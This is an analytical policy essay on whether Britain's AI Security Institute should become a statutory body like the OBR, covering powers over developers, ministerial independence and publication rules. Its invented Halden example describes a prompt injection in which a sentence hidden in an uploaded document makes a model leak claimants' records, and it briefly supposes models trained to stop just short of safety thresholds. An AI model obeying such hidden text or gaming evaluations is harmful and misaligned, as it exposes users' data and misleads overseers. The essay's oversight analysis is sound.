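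The committee's reasons are as much economic as protective. It cites estimates that AI could eventually make the economy up to £400 billion larger, and argues that people will not use AI widely unless they trust it. Narayan had made much the same point about trust in his evidence to the human rights committee, according to UK Parliament's transcript. He and the MPs both want people to trust AI, but they disagree about whether that requires a law.

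### A statute, powers over companies and distance from ministers

Much of the argument about AISI's future treats these as a single reform. Parliament could grant any one of them without the other two.

| Proposal | Statute for AISI | Power over developers | AISI's distance from ministers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government plan, 2024 | Yes | Voluntary commitments become binding | Arm's length |
| Tony Blair Institute | Yes | Existing regulators enforce, or ministers for the time being | Arm's length |
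| ControlAI | Yes | AISI licenses, bans and shuts down | Under a department |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights | Yes | Developers must submit models to AISI; a new regulator can ban them | Not specified |
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | No change proposed | A new regulator enforces | No change proposed |
| Present arrangement | No | None | Inside the Cabinet Office |

A statute would make AISI harder to abolish. It would oblige Anthropic or Google to hand over a model only if it included that requirement, and it would protect AISI from ministers only if it limited their powers over the institute. An Act could name AISI and list its duties but still let the minister direct all its work.

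Parliament could create powers over companies without giving AISI its own statute. It could require developers to give the Secretary of State access to their models, and he could delegate the testing to a directorate. This would probably be the quickest way to get a legal right of access, because it would not require a new organisation. It would also let a minister, rather than an independent tester, choose which companies to investigate.

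Ministers could also reduce their control over AISI through a published agreement, without an Act, but this would not make an unwilling developer cooperate. Political interference and uncooperative developers therefore call for different reforms, though people may worry about both.

### Whether enforcement would end developers' cooperation

The case for leaving AISI without powers is that developers have cooperated with it voluntarily. They gave it more than 30 models to test, and the government says they used its findings to strengthen their safeguards. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. Developers have good reason to welcome this help, since AISI has knowledge of weapons and cyber attacks that private companies lack.

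The same developer might behave differently if a bad result could delay a launch worth billions of pounds. A law can make the company hand over a model, but it's much harder to make its engineers say candidly where they think the model is weak. Lawyers would want to check what the engineers told AISI, and the company might do no more than the law required. Patient safety staff feared something similar when ministers planned to put the health investigators inside a regulator.

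Another argument for cooperation is that American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, and Britain is a small part of their market. The Tony Blair Institute paper accepts that delaying a model only in Britain would do little for safety, because the same model would be available elsewhere. A company that found British rules too burdensome could release its products in Britain late or not at all.

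The argument against relying on AI companies' goodwill is that they can withdraw it. AISI had no legal recourse when Anthropic left it out of testing Mythos 5.1. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI has been highly effective but say its way of working has been under threat. A British law might not have helped with Mythos 5.1, since the pressure on Anthropic reportedly came from the White House.

Even with perfect access for testers, the developer would still decide whether to release a model. Companies told Byrne's committee that they would not release an unsafe model, but the MPs found that each company sets its own safety standard and judges whether it has met it. According to SCL, former employees described commercial pressure and contracts that discouraged staff from speaking out.

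The Tony Blair Institute did not want AISI to become a regulator, but it acknowledged in its paper that companies in other industries often ignore voluntary codes when nobody monitors or enforces them. It wanted somebody to have enforcement powers, even if the government rarely used them.

The worry about cooperation is a reason to keep the power to punish away from the testers, but a poor reason to deny it to every other body. It is also not a strong objection to compulsory testing. HSSIB can demand evidence from hospitals and private companies, and people still have reason to talk to it because it does not punish them. The human rights committee's proposal to require developers to submit their models to AISI could work the same way if another body held the power to impose penalties.

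Separating the two bodies would solve only part of the problem. A new regulator would depend on AISI's evidence, at least at first, so a developer would know that anything it told AISI might lead to a ban. The Tony Blair Institute also expected a new regulatory function to take several years to set up. Giving the powers to AISI would be faster, but would risk the cooperation it already has from developers.

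Australia is considering a way of reducing this risk. On 10 November 2026 its government announced that AI companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their most advanced models and report incidents promptly, with a new regulator to enforce the rules. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) describes further recommendations from a parliamentary committee. Evaluators would work inside the companies with "employee-like access". Regulators could not base penalties on certain information that companies were legally required to disclose, but they could still investigate independently and penalise what they found.

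The Australian committee also suggests that companies training their models abroad could meet the requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes, which includes AISI. That would partly answer the objection about geography, because several countries that accepted each other's tests would be harder for a developer to ignore than one medium-sized country. But Australia has not yet passed the law, so there is no evidence of how developers will react.

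Britain could copy the limit on penalties, but would have to draft it carefully. If AISI found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the regulator would need that finding to stop the release. The law could bar the regulator from fining a company based on what the company had told AISI, while still allowing it to block the model.

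## Applying the budget office's design to AI testing

The think tanks, campaigners and committees that want to change AISI's status have not used the OBR as their model. The closest proposal came in June 2025 from the think tank Policy Exchange. In *Government in the Age of Superintelligence*, de Minckwitz (2025) argued that Britain's political and regulatory structures did not fit the speed of technological change. He proposed an Office for Superintelligence that would operate like the OBR, according to City AM's *Government urged to add AI minister to every department*. This office would give expert guidance to public bodies and audit how well the government had prepared for new technology, but it would not test models. Kanishka Narayan, who has since become the minister for AI, endorsed the paper, so he is at least familiar with the idea of an AI watchdog like the OBR.

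Nobody appears to have worked out in detail how the OBR's design would apply to AI testing. The comparison below is therefore original analysis, and its draft clauses are illustrations that no organisation has proposed.

### Whether AI testing passes the Cabinet Office's tests

A new arm's-length body has to meet at least one of the Cabinet Office's three tests, and AI testing easily meets the one about technical expertise. But AISI already employs the experts it needs as civil servants, so the need for expertise is a weak reason to move it out of a department.

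The impartiality test is less clear-cut. AI testing probably passes, though forecasting had a stronger claim because parties fight elections over growth and tax, but not over how well a model can hack a bank. The government still has an interest in the results of AISI's tests, because ministers want businesses to adopt AI and the government has a partnership with a company whose models AISI tests. Other governments that use AISI's work may also ask whether a British minister can change its findings.

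The fact-finding test fits best, because AISI's measurements are of little use if people suspect that a minister chose the result. Much of AISI's work is confidential advice on national security, which ministers have good reason to control. That supports letting them decide how to respond to a finding, but not letting them influence the finding itself.

The business case would be harder to make. The Cabinet Office's *Public Bodies Handbook Part 2.1* requires it to show why and how a new body would be value for money. Osborne could cite the Treasury's record of optimistic forecasts, but there is no known case of ministers altering or suppressing an AISI finding. The case for moving AISI would have to rest on what ministers could do, and that may not persuade officials who are told to create new bodies only as a last resort.

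### The OBR's provisions and their equivalents

| OBR provision | What AISI has now | Equivalent clause | Would it work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report on the public finances, with discretion over methods | A remit that ministers can rewrite | AISI must examine and report on the dangers of advanced AI models, using methods it chooses | Yes |
| Appointments and dismissals need a committee's consent | Ministers choose the chair; a civil service competition selects the director | A Commons committee must consent to the appointment and dismissal of AISI's leaders | Yes, with a deadline for nominations |
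| Budget promised three years ahead | A share of a department's budget and a conditional promise to 2030 | Ministers set money and computing time three years ahead | Partly |
| Right to government information | Voluntary agreements with developers | Developers must give AISI access before releasing a model in Britain | Partly; it would miss models that nobody sells in Britain |
| Duty to publish every report | No known rule | AISI must publish a summary of each test by a deadline, leaving out dangerous details | Partly |
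| Outside review at least every five years | No known requirement | Outside experts with security clearance review AISI's work every two years | Yes |

A legal duty would change who decides what AISI tests. Ministers can currently give AISI instructions, as Peter Kyle did in 2025. By contrast, when an MP asked the Chancellor that August to commission an OBR study of AI's impact, Treasury minister Emma Reynolds replied that the OBR had discretion over the contents of its publications, according to Parallel Parliament. Under a similar clause, ministers could ask AISI to test a model but not order or forbid the test. Emergencies should probably be an exception, since a government that finds a suspicious model in a hospital's computers can't wait for AISI to make room in its programme.

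The rule that bars the OBR from considering alternatives to the government's policies would need rewording for AI testing. If it stopped testers from telling a developer how to repair a weakness, it would end some of their most useful work. CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* reports that AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that none remained when OpenAI released the model. A ban on recommending government policy would disrupt their work less. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology has already said that AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report* was not intended to make policy recommendations.

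The veto over appointments could transfer to AISI with little change. In its September report, the Treasury Committee remarked in passing that Osborne's argument for the veto might apply to other independent bodies whose chairs the government appoints. It is less clear which MPs should hold a veto over AISI's leaders. Liam Byrne's committee has taken a close interest in AISI, but its job is to scrutinise the business department, and AISI belongs to the Cabinet Office. Piper Alderman reports that an Australian parliamentary committee has recommended a standing committee on AI, and the House of Commons could set up its own.

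A three-year budget would protect AISI less than it protects the OBR. The OBR mainly needs economists, whereas AISI also needs time on supercomputers that it shares with other researchers. A minister could leave AISI's budget alone and still severely disrupt its work by giving its computing time to somebody else, so the clause guaranteeing the budget would have to guarantee computing time too. AISI might also need more money at short notice, because the number and size of the models could grow a great deal in three years.

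For the same reason, a review every five years would be too slow. AISI is three years old, and its methods from 2023 would reveal little about a model released today. Between reviews, AISI could use an advisory panel like the OBR's. According to the Institute for Government, that panel has 26 experts from universities, business and think tanks who scrutinise the OBR's methods and research. In 2023 DSIT had a similar idea for AISI, a panel of experts from different countries and disciplines who would help to assess risks.

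Reviews could also give Parliament a regular chance to reconsider AISI's remit. The Future Governance Forum's *Safety in numbers*, an essay critical of the OBR, cites the economist Leah Downey's view that legislatures should keep revisiting the powers they delegate to experts, partly to remind everyone that the legislature is in charge. That seems especially sensible for AISI, because AI changes every few months.

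### Where the analogy fails

The OBR's right to information works because Parliament can order British officials to hand over British documents. Companies in the United States and China own most of what AISI needs to see, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee describes them as "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". Parliament could still make access for AISI a condition of selling a model in Britain. This would cover the chatbots that most British people use, but it would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic launched for American organisations only. Such a model could be used to attack British computers even if no one in Britain can buy it.

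The Treasury also has its own reason to cooperate with the OBR, because it can't write a Budget without a forecast, whereas a developer can launch a model without AISI. Ministers could create a weaker incentive for developers by refusing to buy any model for public services until AISI had tested it. An American company under pressure from the White House would probably give up those sales, but a company that merely found testing inconvenient might not.

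Judging by its public statements, the government is not yet considering anything as strong as compulsory access. In October it was looking at how to identify and report serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told IT Pro that even this might apply only to the victims, such as operators of essential services, and not to AI companies.

Timing is another difficulty. The Treasury gives the OBR weeks of notice before a Budget, but a developer can release a model whenever it likes and may rush to match a rival's release. AISI could publish its general report on trends on fixed dates, as the OBR does with its forecasts. For individual models, the law would have to set deadlines that run from an event, such as a developer's decision to release.

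Byrne's committee has similarly recommended a new assessment whenever a high-risk system's capabilities, safeguards or use change materially, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. But developers change their models constantly, so AISI would need discretion over which changes to examine. Otherwise it could spend most of its time on minor updates.

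The OBR can publish its reports in full, but AISI would have to publish summaries that leave out the dangerous parts. Somebody outside the government would then have to read those parts to check that AISI had good reason to leave them out. The Intelligence and Security Committee would be a natural choice, since its members come from both Houses of Parliament and can see secret material.

Even a strict publication rule would leave a period in which ministers know a result and the public doesn't. Sousa (2025), in *A proposal for reforming the UK's fiscal policy process*, complains that the Treasury selectively briefed the press about the forecasts for more than three months before the November 2025 Budget, while the OBR remained silent. He bases this on 14 *Financial Times* articles. AISI would have the same problem with both the minister and the developer, because each would know the result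 and could tell journalists only the parts that suited them.

A warning about AI is also much harder to check than a forecast of borrowing. If AISI finds that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon and no attack follows, AISI may have been wrong, the developer may have fixed the fault because of the warning, or nobody may have tried. Testers also sometimes underestimate what a system can do, as DSIT acknowledged in 2023. A year later, the AI Safety Institute described evaluation as "still very much an open science" with no single definitive test.

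Some of AISI's work could still be scored. It could compare the past trends it measured with how the next models perform, or count the weaknesses it missed that other testers found. A developer could hide known faults in a model and see how many AISI finds. These checks would show how competent its testers are, but not whether AISI had judged the danger to society correctly.

People criticise forecasters' judgement even when they can check the results. Aikman argues in *Make the OBR boring again* that attacks on the OBR will continue unless it has a framework of rules for decisions such as its estimate of productivity growth. AISI could likewise publish its methods in advance, except where this would help a developer train a model to pass. The New Economics Foundation's *A democratic fiscal framework* (2025) proposes a committee to judge disagreements between the Treasury and the official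 forecaster. A similar committee could judge any remaining disputes between AISI and developers. It might suit AI better than economics, because AISI and a developer can't wait several years to see which of them was right.

The OBR's forecasts matter so much to ministers largely because they show whether the Chancellor will meet the fiscal targets. AI has no official equivalent of those targets, and Byrne's committee puts this first on its list of gaps. AISI can report that a model completed half of a set of hacking tasks, but the government has not said whether half is too many.

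Ministers could set thresholds, as the Chancellor sets targets, and leave AISI to judge whether a model had crossed them. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* calls for a bill that classifies AI systems by risk and puts heavier duties on the riskier ones, which would require something of this kind. Official thresholds would probably do more for AISI's influence than a change in its legal form, because a minister would find it more awkward to ignore a breach of his own rule than a worrying test score.

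Thresholds carry risks too. The Future Governance Forum thinks that the OBR's numbers have crowded out political judgement, citing the 2025 welfare reforms. When the OBR found that the planned cuts would save £1.6 billion less than ministers had expected, the Chancellor made further cuts to fill the gap, and Labour MPs rebelled. AI developers might train a model to stop just short of a threshold, and ministers might treat everything below it as safe. It would be better if a breach obliged ministers to announce their response, without dictating what it should be.

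### What independence would cost

Legislation is slow compared with AI progress. Labour's AI bill has still not appeared, and even ARIA, which had the government's full support, took almost two years to set up. If the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every five months, it would grow about 28-fold in two years. An Act written for today's models could be out of date before it took effect.

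AISI can keep working in the meantime, and Burnham could immediately give MPs a veto over his choice of its leaders, as Osborne did for the OBR before it had a statute. The interim period might never end, as happened with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Ministers could reduce that risk by publishing a draft bill at the start and setting a date for introducing it.

To keep the law from becoming outdated, the Tony Blair Institute recommends a narrow, flexible bill that would come into force in stages. The bill would let others make technical decisions, such as where to set thresholds, what kind of access developers have to give, and what format reports should take. It matters who makes these decisions, because a minister with that power could weaken AISI's tests without going back to Parliament.

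AISI pays some staff far more than normal civil service rates, and a new body might need new permission to do so. An Act could let AISI set its own pay, as ARIA does, though the Treasury might resist giving that freedom to more bodies. A transfer could also unsettle staff, who have already been through one reorganisation this year. Some would probably leave even if ministers promised to preserve their contracts and pensions.

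The OBR's accidental early release of its forecast in 2025 shows the risk of small organisations holding secrets, and a leak from AISI would be more dangerous than a leak of a Chancellor's tax plans. However, AISI has nearly four times as many staff as the OBR and could stay on the government's secure networks after a change of status. It would then depend somewhat on the government, as the OBR does, but that seems reasonable for computer security. An independent body can also be held to account for its failures. The OBR says that its non-executive members wrote to the chair of the Treasury Committee with the main lessons on the day the National Cyber Security Centre's report came out.

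AISI's links with the intelligence agencies would be harder to protect. The agencies might confide less in an organisation with a legal duty to publish. An information clause like the OBR's could help, because what the agencies know about weapons and cyber attacks is government information, and Parliament can give AISI a right to that more easily than a right to an American company's model. But the agencies would insist on exceptions, and a legal right is little use to testers who don't know what to ask for. AISI and the agencies would probably learn more by lending each other staff.

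The objection about access is the hardest to answer. An Act could oblige ministers to help AISI obtain models, but nobody could measure how hard a prime minister had argued with the White House. Ministers would still have their own reasons to seek access, though they might not try as hard. Herbie Bradley, who helped to set up AISI, told CEPA that it succeeded through "political will early on, freedom to operate, funding, and attracting top talent". An Act could protect its freedom to operate and perhaps some of its funding, but it could not guarantee political will.

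On balance, AISI most needs ministers' help when it is trying to get access to a model, and most needs protection from them once it has a result. A reform could leave ministers responsible for negotiating access and let AISI alone decide how to test the model and what to publish. Ministers might still be tempted to punish AISI by neglecting the negotiations, but the prime minister would at least remain involved in them.

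### An invented example

The following case is invented. An American company called Halden offers AISI a new model on 1 March and plans to release it on 22 March. British ministers intend to announce on the release day that the model will answer questions from benefit claimants. On 10 March AISI discovers that a sentence hidden in an uploaded document can make the model send a claimant's records to a stranger. The attack works four times in ten, and Halden says that a proper repair will take until mid-April.

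Suppose first that AISI is a directorate, as it is today. Its director tells Halden and the minister about the fault on 10 March. The minister may ring Halden's chief executive the next day and refuse to sign the contract until the fault is gone. Halden may well then postpone the release, and the public gets a safer model without ever hearing about the problem. Or the minister may care more about his announcement. He asks AISI to repeat its tests on a larger scale, which takes until April, and his officials mark the first result as sensitive. The model comes out on 22 March. The minister has broken no rule, and nobody outside the government and Halden knows there is a finding to ask about.

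If AISI were an executive agency with a published charter, the minister would still be in charge and could make the same phone call. The charter in this example gives the agency control over its findings and requires a summary within 30 days of a model's release. When the minister asks for a delay, the agency records his request in a public log and publishes its summary on 21 April, without describing how the attack works. The minister could override the charter or arrange for a more compliant chief executive, but MPs and journalists could see him do it. The weakness is the deadline, which leaves claimants exposed for a month.

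If AISI were set up like the OBR, it might get its result later. Halden knows that no minister can soften the finding, so its lawyers attend every meeting, its engineers answer more slowly, and AISI discovers the fault on 14 March instead of 10 March. The Act in this example requires a short public warning by the day of release. AISI shows the minister the text on 21 March and publishes it the next morning. He can still announce the contract, but he would have to explain why he was ignoring an official warning, so he probably waits.

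In all three versions, Halden can release the model to everyone else, because none gives AISI the power to block the release. Halden may also resent the warning and offer its next model to AISI later, or not at all, unless the law makes access compulsory.

The statutory body does best here because the minister in the example wants to suppress the result. If no minister had planned to buy the model, the directorate would have found the fault just as early as the agency and could have asked a minister to press for a repair. The deadline also matters, because a directorate that kept to a rule of publishing by the release date would have warned claimants a month before the chartered agency did.

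### Reforms that need no Act

Burnham could introduce several of the OBR's protections himself. He could begin by publishing a charter that lets AISI choose its methods, allows ministers to request tests but not prevent them, and fixes the institute's budget and computing time for three years. The National Infrastructure Commission's charter was easy to change because MPs never voted on it. Burnham could ask the Commons to approve AISI's charter, and he could promise to seek a vote before changing it. A later prime minister could break that promise but would have to do so openly.

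A log of ministerial contacts at the AI Security Institute (AISI) would need more care than the OBR's. The institute describes itself as being "in the heart of the UK government", and its leaders presumably talk to ministers and their advisers all the time, so a list of every conversation would be long and useless. The log should record only contacts about an unpublished finding or about what AISI should test. It should also cover such contacts with developers, who have at least as much reason as ministers to want a result changed. AISI could delay publishing entries that would reveal a secret.

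A pre-appointment hearing would let MPs question the government's candidate for chair before they take the job. Ministers could agree in advance to accept the committee's verdict, as Osborne did. The same process would be harder to use for the director, because the civil service must recruit on merit and a vote by politicians could make the post look partisan. MPs can already question AISI's leaders once they are in office. AISI gave evidence on 13 October alongside senior officials, after former employees and current representatives of the AI companies had done so, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

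A fixed publication rule would probably achieve the most. AISI would publish a summary of its findings on the day a developer released a model, or as soon as possible afterwards if the tests were unfinished. If it withheld something, it would publish a notice giving the general reason and identifying who made the decision. Developers might object because their present agreements with AISI may require confidentiality. Access is voluntary, so they could refuse to sign new agreements. AISI might have to begin with willing companies and leave the others to explain why they were reluctant.

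The same rule could require AISI to publish a regular list of major new models, showing which ones it had tested before release. In 2024 MPs heard suggestions that some developers had denied AISI access. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* called on the next government to name any developers that had refused and to report their justification. A list compiled by AISI would be better than an announcement by ministers, who may have diplomatic reasons to say nothing. In September 2026 the list would have shown the public that AISI had not tested Mythos 5.1, without anyone having to accuse the White House.

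A hostile government could quickly abandon all these reforms. A statute offers more protection, though the New Economics Foundation argues that even the OBR is vulnerable to anti-democratic politics and that trying to bolster such institutions is "doomed to fail". That seems too pessimistic about ordinary governments, which often give up a plan when it becomes embarrassing or takes too long. The reforms would also produce new evidence about whether ministers interfere with testing. If ministers followed the charter for two years and the log recorded no attempts to influence a finding, there would be less reason to create a new body. If they broke it, advocates of an Act would have an example of interference, which they now lack.
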